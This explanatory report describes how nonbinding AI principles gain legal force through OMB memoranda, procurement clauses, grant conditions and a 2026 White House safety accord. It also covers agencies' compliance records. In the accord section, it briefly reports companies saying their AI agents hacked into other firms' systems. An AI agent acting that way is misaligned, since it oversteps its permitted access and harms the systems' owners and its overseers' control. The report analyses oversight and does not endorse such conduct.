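# How nonbinding AI principles become enforceable through procurement and agency guidance

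## What makes an AI principle nonbinding, and what makes one enforceable?

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for documents that set expectations of conduct but that no government can directly enforce. These include professional codes, private technical standards, statements of principle and voluntary pledges. Much of what governments and companies have written about how to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) is soft law, and a developer does not break the law by ignoring it.

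Some of these documents acquire legal force later, when someone with legal power uses their wording. In the United States, a budget office may order agencies to follow a set of principles, or a purchasing officer may write them into a contract. A legislature may reward firms that comply with them, and a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The text of a principle can stay the same, but putting it in a different legal document changes who owes a duty and who can act when someone breaks it.

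The definition above follows Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Marchant also counts some internal arrangements as soft law, such as oversight by a company's board of directors. Hard law includes statutes and regulations, which bind everyone they cover, whether or not they agreed. Agencies write regulations under powers granted by Congress, normally after publishing a draft and considering public comments. A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, but a court will enforce it. A voluntary pledge somewhat resembles a contract because the company consents, but normally nobody gives the company anything in exchange or gains a right to sue it.

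Marchant thought in 2019 that AI would be governed mostly by soft law for some years, because it spans many industries and agencies and develops faster than agencies can write rules. He called soft law a second-best solution. Only careful firms comply, and the wording is often too general for anyone to measure compliance.

### The main documents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. They consist of five principles for those who build or run AI systems, covering matters such as transparency, robustness and accountability, and five recommendations for governments. They carry political weight because member governments agreed to them, but they impose no legal duty.

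Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, is harder to classify. It sets out nine principles for federal agencies' own use of AI outside defence and national security (the use should be lawful, accurate, understandable and so on) and tells agencies to publish inventories of that use. A president can give orders to agencies, so the order is binding within the executive branch. But people outside government can't enforce it in court, because it includes the standard clause saying that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. It also places no duty on the companies that sell AI to agencies.

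In a 2020 statute, Congress asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST, a federal agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies, issued the first version of the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (decide who is responsible and under what policies), "map" (work out where a system will operate and what could go wrong), "measure" (test and track those risks) and "manage" (prioritise and treat them). NIST set no acceptable level of risk and does not certify anyone, so a company can say it uses the framework, but there is no official pass or fail.

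The fourth document is a set of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made at the White House in July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Outside researchers have since scored how well the companies kept them.

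### How common is enforcement?

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant tried to find out how many AI soft-law programmes have any means of enforcement. They ran a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field, and put the results in a public database. According to *Soft law 2.0*, their article on the OECD's AI website, a programme had to fit the definition of soft law, deal with the governance of AI methods or applications, and have appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001. They described each one using 14 variables and labelled its text with 93 themes and sub-themes.

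Of the 634 entries in the database, 344 are recommendations and strategies and 158 are statements of principle. Only 60 are standards, and only 16 are certification or voluntary programmes. This imbalance matters because a contract can cite a standard or a certificate far more easily than a strategy. Governments were also more active than one might expect in a field associated with self-regulation. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Gutierrez and Marchant, attributes 36% of the entries to the public sector.

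Marchant reported in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The Brookings article has a consistent figure, with about 30% publicly mentioning a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

Even that 30% is probably too high, because the researchers counted staff training, internal procedures, indicators and advisory committees as mechanisms, alongside verification by third parties. A company that promised to train its employees in AI ethics would therefore count towards the 30%, although no outsider could enforce the promise. On the other hand, the researchers coded only what programmes mention in public, so they would have missed mechanisms that an organisation did not publish. The count is also worldwide, stops in 2019, and includes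 only the OECD Principles of the four documents above.

### Four tests

Whom a principle binds, by what legal instrument, who can enforce it, and what the penalty is are better guides to whether it has force than a mention of enforcement.

In 2018 California's legislature passed a concurrent resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles that participants had agreed on at a conference the year before. A concurrent resolution only records the legislature's opinion. It places no duty on developers, so nobody can enforce it or penalize a developer for ignoring the principles. Marchant took the resolution as an early sign of soft law becoming regulation, which it may have been.

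A principle can pass through several instruments before it reaches a company. In federal purchasing, the president usually starts the process by signing an executive order. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then sends agencies a memorandum on how to carry it out. Officials may turn those instructions into purchasing rules, either in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, or in an agency's own supplement to it. A contracting officer then puts the resulting clause into a contract. The company takes on duties only when it signs that contract, and until then they fall on the government's own staff.

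Grants work similarly. The awarding agency attaches conditions, and a university or a state accepts them when it accepts the award. Guidance documents, by contrast, let an agency state its policy or its reading of a law without going through the procedure that a binding regulation needs. They therefore cannot create new duties by themselves, though people who deal with the agency often have good reason to pay attention to them.

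| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | Everyone it covers | Agencies, prosecutors, sometimes private plaintiffs | Fines, damages, court orders, sometimes prison |
| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president | Reprimand or dismissal of officials |
| OMB memorandum | Federal agencies | OMB and the White House | Pressure through budget and management reviews |
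| Contract clause | The company that signed | The agency that is buying | Lost payment, damages, termination |
| Grant condition | The recipient | The agency that awards the money | Suspended or reclaimed funds |
| Guidance document | Nobody by itself | Nobody directly | Nothing directly |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody in law | Nobody directly | Reputation |

### The 2026 Accord

The most prominent recent pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, belongs in the bottom row. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang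 of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, are not on the list. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

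There are four commitments, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, went through them in some detail:

1. Each company should have internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its frontier models (its most advanced ones) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
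2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and see that the company deals with what they find.

The two-page text, one page of which is signatures, is not legally binding. As Mascellino noted, it creates no new regulatory requirements. Neither agencies nor the public gain a right to enforce it, and a company that drops out faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility that it may one day make sense to codify the steps in law.

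Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented the Accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society went further, telling Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

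Within days, Trump announced something resembling an enforcer, a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. Such a warning may well influence a company that depends on the government's goodwill, but it does not make the Accord something a court could apply.

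On 3 December 2026 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce what Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, described as a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

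The dates don't change the answers to any of the four tests, but they make the promises much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, a kind of factual question that the OECD Principles rarely raise. Precision also makes a promise more useful to anyone who wants to put it in a contract, or to a regulator who treats a broken public promise as deception of consumers. It does less to improve the content of the controls, because the companies set their own minimum standards and each hires the auditor that will assess it.

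### Indirect enforcement

If whoever wrote a principle cannot enforce it, others might. Marchant calls this indirect enforcement, and most of the ways AI principles gain force rely on it. An insurer can refuse liability cover to a firm without a suitable programme for managing AI risk. A funder can make a grant conditional on a code of conduct, a journal can require certain practices before it publishes a paper, and a company can require its business partners to be certified. Marchant adds that the FTC can act against a firm that publicly commits to a code and then does not follow it, and that a court hearing an injury claim can accept a departure from a private standard as evidence that the firm did not take reasonable care.

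In each case, the penalty for breaking the principle comes from a relationship that already exists. The insurer has no authority over AI, but it can withhold cover that the firm needs. The four tests must therefore be applied to that relationship. For an insurance condition, the principle supplies only the wording, while the policy is the instrument, the insurer is the enforcer and loss of cover is the penalty.

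How well indirect enforcement works for AI was mostly conjecture when Marchant wrote in 2019. He listed what insurers, funders and journals could do, and his precedent for the insurers came from nanotechnology, where some had required risk management programmes. The Carnegie Council article has a stronger example from stem cell research, where the leading journals require proof that authors followed agreed research standards. Marchant considers this a powerful incentive. He names credible indirect enforcement and perceived legitimacy as the two things that made soft law more effective.

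Marchant also explains why AI may be a harder case. Companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work with other firms' products or improve their reputation. They have much less reason to follow one that reduces their profit, such as one that requires them to give up techniques for manipulating users. To get them to comply, the outside party needs to control something valuable enough to outweigh the loss. Marchant's 2019 list does not mention government purchasing separately, but a federal agency that buys AI is a business partner in his sense, and a very large one.

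## Do White House budget office memoranda bind federal agencies in practice?

Federal agencies treat OMB's memoranda on AI as orders. They appoint the officials and file the reports the memoranda require, and they occasionally shut down a system. But they also miss deadlines without any visible penalty, and the current memorandum lets each agency decide which of its systems fall under the strictest rules.

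OMB issued the first of these memoranda, M-24-10, in March 2024 under President Biden and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 under President Trump. Both cover how agencies use AI. Separate memoranda (M-24-18, its successor M-25-22, and M-26-04 on language models) cover how agencies buy it.

### From principles to orders

Executive Order 13960 required agencies to inventory their AI applications and to bring each one into line with the order's nine principles or retire it. But the order does not specify how often AI should be "regularly monitored", by whom or for what. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) set specific minimum practices for uses of AI that affect the public's rights or safety.

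OMB gives agencies orders on the president's behalf, and Congress has added a statutory basis for its guidance on AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and agencies to publish plans for following it. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made agencies' inventories of their AI uses a statutory requirement.

The two Acts also widened OMB's reach. Executive Order 13960 did not cover independent regulatory agencies, which the president controls less directly, but the Acts define "agency" broadly enough to include them. OMB director Russell Vought (2025) relied on that definition in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to apply M-25-21 to them. Even the Federal Reserve complies with the reporting duty, and its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the 2020 Act and M-25-21 as the reasons for its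 publication.

As with Executive Order 13960, people outside government usually can't sue over a breach of the memorandum. Vought wrote that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public, and courts generally regard such documents as internal management. A plaintiff therefore has to identify a law that the agency broke. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that Congress required, such as publishing an inventory, if the plaintiff can show some harm from the agency's failure to do so. Someone who loses a benefit can also challenge that decision under the benefits statute or the Constitution.

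### What M-25-21 requires

Most of the burden falls on "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
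- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The memorandum lists 15 categories of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding eligibility for benefits. An official can overcome the presumption by documenting why a use does not meet the definition and notifying the agency's chief AI officer, the senior official each agency must appoint to oversee its AI. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

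For each high-impact use, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** The tests should reflect the outcomes the agency expects in the real world, and the agency must also plan how to reduce the risks. If the vendor withholds the code or model, the agency has to query the system and observe its outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results.
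2. **An impact assessment.** This document covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system comments on it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff must look for falling performance, security problems, violations of rights, and changes in the system or its setting.
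4. **Training.** Operators must learn to interpret the output of the particular system and act on it.
5. **Human oversight.** It must suit the use, with a fail-safe against significant harm where practicable.
6. **Remedies.** People affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The agency can adapt an existing appeals process.
7. **Feedback.** Users and the public need a way to comment, where appropriate, and the agency must use what they tell it.

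These duties are mostly procedural. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so an agency can find in testing that a model errs fairly often and still decide the risk is acceptable. The guidance also has substantive gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that OMB's AI guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified (GAO, 2026).

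Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. One of the two exceptions is for pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer has certified. The agency must still apply the practices to these pilots where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

The other exception is a waiver. The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate this decision, may waive a practice for a particular system after making a written risk assessment. The officer must find that the practice would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver must be recertified every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary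 of it by the April deadline.

The rules exclude AI in national security systems and exempt the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The Defense Department must follow the practices for its AI outside national security systems, but it does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses.

### A benefits model, step by step

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits has used a purchased model since 2025 to estimate how likely each recipient is to have become ineligible. Determining continued eligibility is on the list, so the agency starts by presuming that the model is high-impact.

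The agency then has to determine how caseworkers use the score. If a high score leads them to suspend payment, the score is a principal basis for the decision. If the score only affects which files they open first, and they decide each case on the medical evidence, an official may conclude that the use is not high-impact. The official sends the reasons to the chief AI officer, and the seven practices no longer apply. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time.

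Suppose the agency finds that caseworkers rely on the score. The vendor won't share the model, so staff run past cases with known outcomes through it and count how often it flags people who were still eligible. They write the impact assessment, have a colleague from another team review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. They train the caseworkers and make sure no payment stops automatically. Recipients can already appeal a suspension, so the agency extends that process to errors in the score. It also opens a channel for comments and schedules regular checks.

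If all this is in place by 3 April 2026, the agency can keep using the model. If the independent review is missing, the chief AI officer can waive it, but only on one of two permitted grounds, and a staff shortage does not clearly meet either. Otherwise the agency must stop using the model and return to its earlier method of choosing cases until it fixes the problem. A recipient whose benefits stopped because the agency kept using a noncompliant model could appeal the suspension, but could not enforce the requirement to stop using the model.

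### The compliance record

Compliance with the early orders was poor. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford checked each requirement in the AI in Government Act, Executive Order 13960 and an earlier order on AI leadership. From public information, they could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies they checked had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Their method would miss anything an agency did without publishing it, although publication was itself one of the requirements.

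Auditors with better access also found incomplete compliance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 10 of 23 major civilian agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Only five of the 20 agencies with AI uses had given comprehensive information about each one. OMB was also late, and had still not issued guidance on agencies' use of AI almost three years after Congress told it to. GAO made 35 recommendations, and agencies had implemented four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

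Agencies have since reported many more AI uses, with 3,611 in the 2025 inventory, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, while GovExec, starting from a lower 2024 total, puts it at 105%. Some of the growth comes only from better disclosure. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had started to include research and development uses it had not reported before.

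The entries about risk are much weaker. Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, and Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information about safeguards. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the practice. Agencies had to send OMB their inventories in December 2025, more than three months before the deadline for the practices, so they may have filled some of the gaps later.

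What happened at the deadline is therefore better evidence. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with updated inventories. The results varied widely:

| Agency | What it did by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
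| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or stopped anything noncompliant |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; listed no appeals process for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still fell short |
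| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

The order to comply or stop changed some agencies' behaviour. Veterans Affairs completed a large amount of paperwork and withdrew systems that were not ready. But five large departments published no update by the deadline, and FedScoop reported no sanction against any of them.

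The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had mostly filled in the risk fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" and deleted its risk information. ICE had also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants awaiting decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The retirement may show the shutdown duty working, but DHS did not respond to questions, and Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, guessed that the tool hadn't helped.

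Agencies have rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the tool did not need a waiver because the department had labelled it as not high-impact. The most likely reason waivers are rare is that labelling a system as not high-impact is easier. That requires a written explanation and removes all seven duties at once, whereas a waiver requires a risk assessment, the chief AI officer's personal decision, a report to OMB and yearly renewal. M-25-21 calls for public summaries of both waivers and findings that a system is not high-impact, but OMB's reporting instructions set a date only for waivers.

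### What counts as a "principal basis"?

Under M-24-10, the safeguards applied if AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. M-25-21 covers fewer systems because it requires the output to be a principal basis for a decision, and an output can strongly influence a decision without being one. Among uses that Brookings could match across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not a principal basis. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not".

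Agencies also apply the wording inconsistently. Within DHS, ICE exempted uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses whose output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, tried to clarify the matter for recruitment. Its director's memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), advised that AI which screens or summarises applications is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. OPM's chief information officer said the aim was to help "overly cautious" agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center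 for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool which assesses and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets hired, yet is not covered by the safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

The disagreement is about what reviewers do. Kupor accepts that if officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact whatever the formal procedure. His conditions are also demanding, since an official should consult the whole application and be able to reach the same result without the summary. An agency that followed these conditions would keep a real human check but save less time. If an agency ignored them, its use would fall outside OPM's reading of the exemption, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the evidence is in individual hiring files.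 Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

### Canada's alternative

Canada has used a test similar to Friedler's since 2019. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in administrative decisions, so it would cover the benefits model above even if the model only made recommendations. A department answers a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, and a human must make the final decision at the top two. The department must publish the assessment.

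This makes it harder for an agency to avoid the requirements by defining its tools narrowly, and a published assessment contains far more detail than a row in an American inventory, but departments have published few. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues catalogued about 300 automated tools that the Canadian government had used or tried, when the official portal held only around 20 assessments. That gap overstates noncompliance, because the directive does not apply to many of those tools, which either do not inform administrative decisions or are too old. But it suggests that a broader definition alone does not produce a full public record. Like the American system, the directive relies on departments to assess themselves and on a central office to follow up with them.

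### Can the next president undo it?

A president can replace a memorandum without Congress, so there is good reason to doubt that its contents will last. The 2025 transition partly tested this. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 stayed in force until April, when M-25-21 replaced it.

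Agencies kept a surprising amount, including their chief AI officers, inventories, compliance plans, most of the minimum practices and the duty to stop noncompliant uses. They no longer had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, or to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The threshold for the safeguards also rose, as described above.

The deadline for compliance also slipped. Under M-24-10, agencies had to comply or stop using noncompliant systems by 1 December 2024, unless they had requested an extension by mid-October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. M-25-21 set a new deadline 16 months after the first. Agencies that had ignored the first deadline therefore got more time, and many of the systems that missed the second had by then been subject to similar rules for two years.

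Whether the remaining duties last depends on where each one comes from. Statutes require the inventories and compliance plans, so a president cannot abolish them alone. Neither Act requires the seven practices or the shutdown duty, so a future OMB could drop them in a new memorandum. The duties could also face a harder test than they did in 2025, because the underlying principles came from Trump's own first-term order, although Biden had kept that order too.

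## How does a memorandum become a term in an AI vendor's contract?

A requirement in an executive order or an OMB memorandum binds an AI vendor only once it is in a contract that the vendor has signed. Each agency first updates its purchasing policy, then drafts a clause and a "prescription" that tells contracting officers which contracts need the clause. An officer puts the clause into the solicitation (the invitation to bid) and later into the contract. The vendor that signs becomes the main contractor and puts the same term or a version of it into its subcontracts, a practice lawyers call flow-down.

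A subcontractor owes its duty to the main contractor and not to the government. An agency with a complaint about a model therefore normally has to pursue the company it signed with, even if a different company trained the model.

Officials can reword the requirement at every step, and with the rules on language models they did so repeatedly.

### The purchasing memoranda

OMB issued its first memorandum devoted to buying AI, M-24-18, in September 2024. It told agencies to manage the risks of AI through their contracts and to avoid depending on a single vendor. M-25-22, which replaced it in April 2025, tells agencies to favour American AI, keep the rights to government data, and bar vendors from training commercial products on that data without explicit permission.

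Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

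OMB's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out the executive order. From 11 December 2025, every new solicitation or order for an LLM had to include contractual requirements on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.

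Agencies should add the requirements to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option, the government's right to extend a contract. This timing helps the agency because a vendor that wants the extension has a reason to accept the new requirements.

M-26-04 has two levels of disclosure. In every solicitation for an LLM, the agency must request:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
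- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example because the public will use the model. It can request the system prompts (the model's standing instructions) for handling incomplete or contradictory information, and a description of the content filters. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, details of any training outside the United States, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. A reseller may have to disclose how it modified someone else's model. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

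Large developers already publish most of the minimum package, so a vendor can often supply it without changing its model. OMB sets no test or passing score for either principle, so each agency has to judge from the documents whether a model complies.

The memorandum exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and AI that an agency is examining in an enforcement action. Agencies need not apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, but should check these models against the principles before use. For models an agency builds itself, and for AI other than LLMs, the agency decides whether to apply the requirements using factors in an appendix.

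OMB also advises agencies to describe the requirements in the contract as "material" to eligibility and payment. That wording supports termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and it can matter under the False Claims Act if a vendor makes false statements about compliance. M-26-04 expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB extends it. Clauses in contracts already signed by then would remain in force until the contract ends or the parties change them.

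### Energy's clause and the Pentagon's templates

The Department of Energy issued its acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on 8 May, about two months after OMB's deadline. The letter took effect immediately and gives contracting officers a ready-made clause. They must add it to new contracts in which AI is a "predominant function" of what the department is buying, and should add it to existing contracts before extending them. The letter does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

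The clause is much more detailed than the memorandum. A contractor must test for systematic bias, including with "prompt pairs" (matched questions that differ only in, for example, their political slant), and re-verify compliance every year. It must give advance written notice of material changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. If the department finds a material failure, it notifies the contractor in writing and sets a period for fixing the problem. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or terminate the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier.

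Energy also reworded the principles. The letter's definitions include the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but only the clause binds the vendor, and it instead requires the vendor to document the subjects on which the system is less reliable. A user who gets a confident answer to an unsettled question may never see that document.

The Department of Energy's neutrality requirement goes further than the president's order. The order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgments, while the department's contractor must "ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint. Taken literally, this conflicts with truth-seeking, because an accurate answer about the age of the Earth disadvantages the viewpoint that it is a few thousand years old. The department presumably would not object to that answer, but under this wording the contractor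 has to rely on the department's good sense.

The Pentagon took longer and standardized less of the wording. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department's director of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent three templates to acquisition leaders on 20 October. The office requesting the AI uses the first to select the disclosures the purchase needs. The second is solicitation language specifying the documents vendors are to provide, and the third is contract language for the statement of work. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department may tailor the templates to the purchase and its level of risk. Two Pentagon contracts for the same model could therefore contain different duties.

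### Accuracy and uncertainty, from the order to the clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies across the government can order. A clause that GSA puts into those contracts can therefore apply to many agencies' purchases at once.

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, a few days before OMB's deadline, under the title *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A second draft followed on 17 June and the final text at the end of September. The truth-seeking principle changed as follows:

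| Text | Duty concerning accuracy and uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Agencies must buy LLMs that are truthful and acknowledge uncertainty |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Nearly the same definition; agencies must address it in contracts |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | The contractor must make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its AI system follows the principle |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The contractor must "ensure" that its LLM follows the principle |
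| GSA final text, effective 19 October 2026 | The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM for accuracy |

The June draft was the strictest. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out that without the words "commercial efforts", a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by citing the model supplier's commercial practices.

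Suppose an official asks a purchased model how many people died in a historical famine. Reliable estimates differ widely, but the model gives a single figure with no caveat. The answer falls short of the principle in the executive order, but the order places no duty on the vendor. Under the March wording, the agency would have had to show that the vendor had not made commercial efforts to prevent such answers. Under the June wording, a pattern of such answers could have put the vendor in breach regardless of its efforts. The final text makes effort relevant again, so the agency has to look at how the vendor designed, trained and configured the model, and one bad answer would be weak evidence.

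Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quoted the final sentence in full. GSA dropped the word "truthful" and shortened "historical accuracy" to "accuracy". It kept the phrase about uncertainty almost intact but put it in an odd place. The "reasonable efforts" apply to designing the model. A second "must" then introduces the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, and its grammatical subject is the contractor. GSA surely meant that the model should acknowledge uncertainty. It is less clear whether reasonable efforts are enough to meet that duty too, and a vendor and an agency could plausibly argue opposite sides.

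The wording on neutrality changed repeatedly. Trump's order gave "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma. OMB left the example out of M-26-04, and GSA put it back in its March draft, then removed it in June. The March draft also omitted the exception for judgments that a user asks for, which could have left vendors unsure whether their models were allowed to draft a partisan speech on request. The final text drops the entire ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments.

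A company that sells one model both directly to the Energy Department and through GSA can therefore have different duties derived from the same memorandum. Energy's clause requires the model to give neutral answers by default, while GSA's has no equivalent requirement, though GSA kept the right to test for ideological content.

### How the rest of the clause changed

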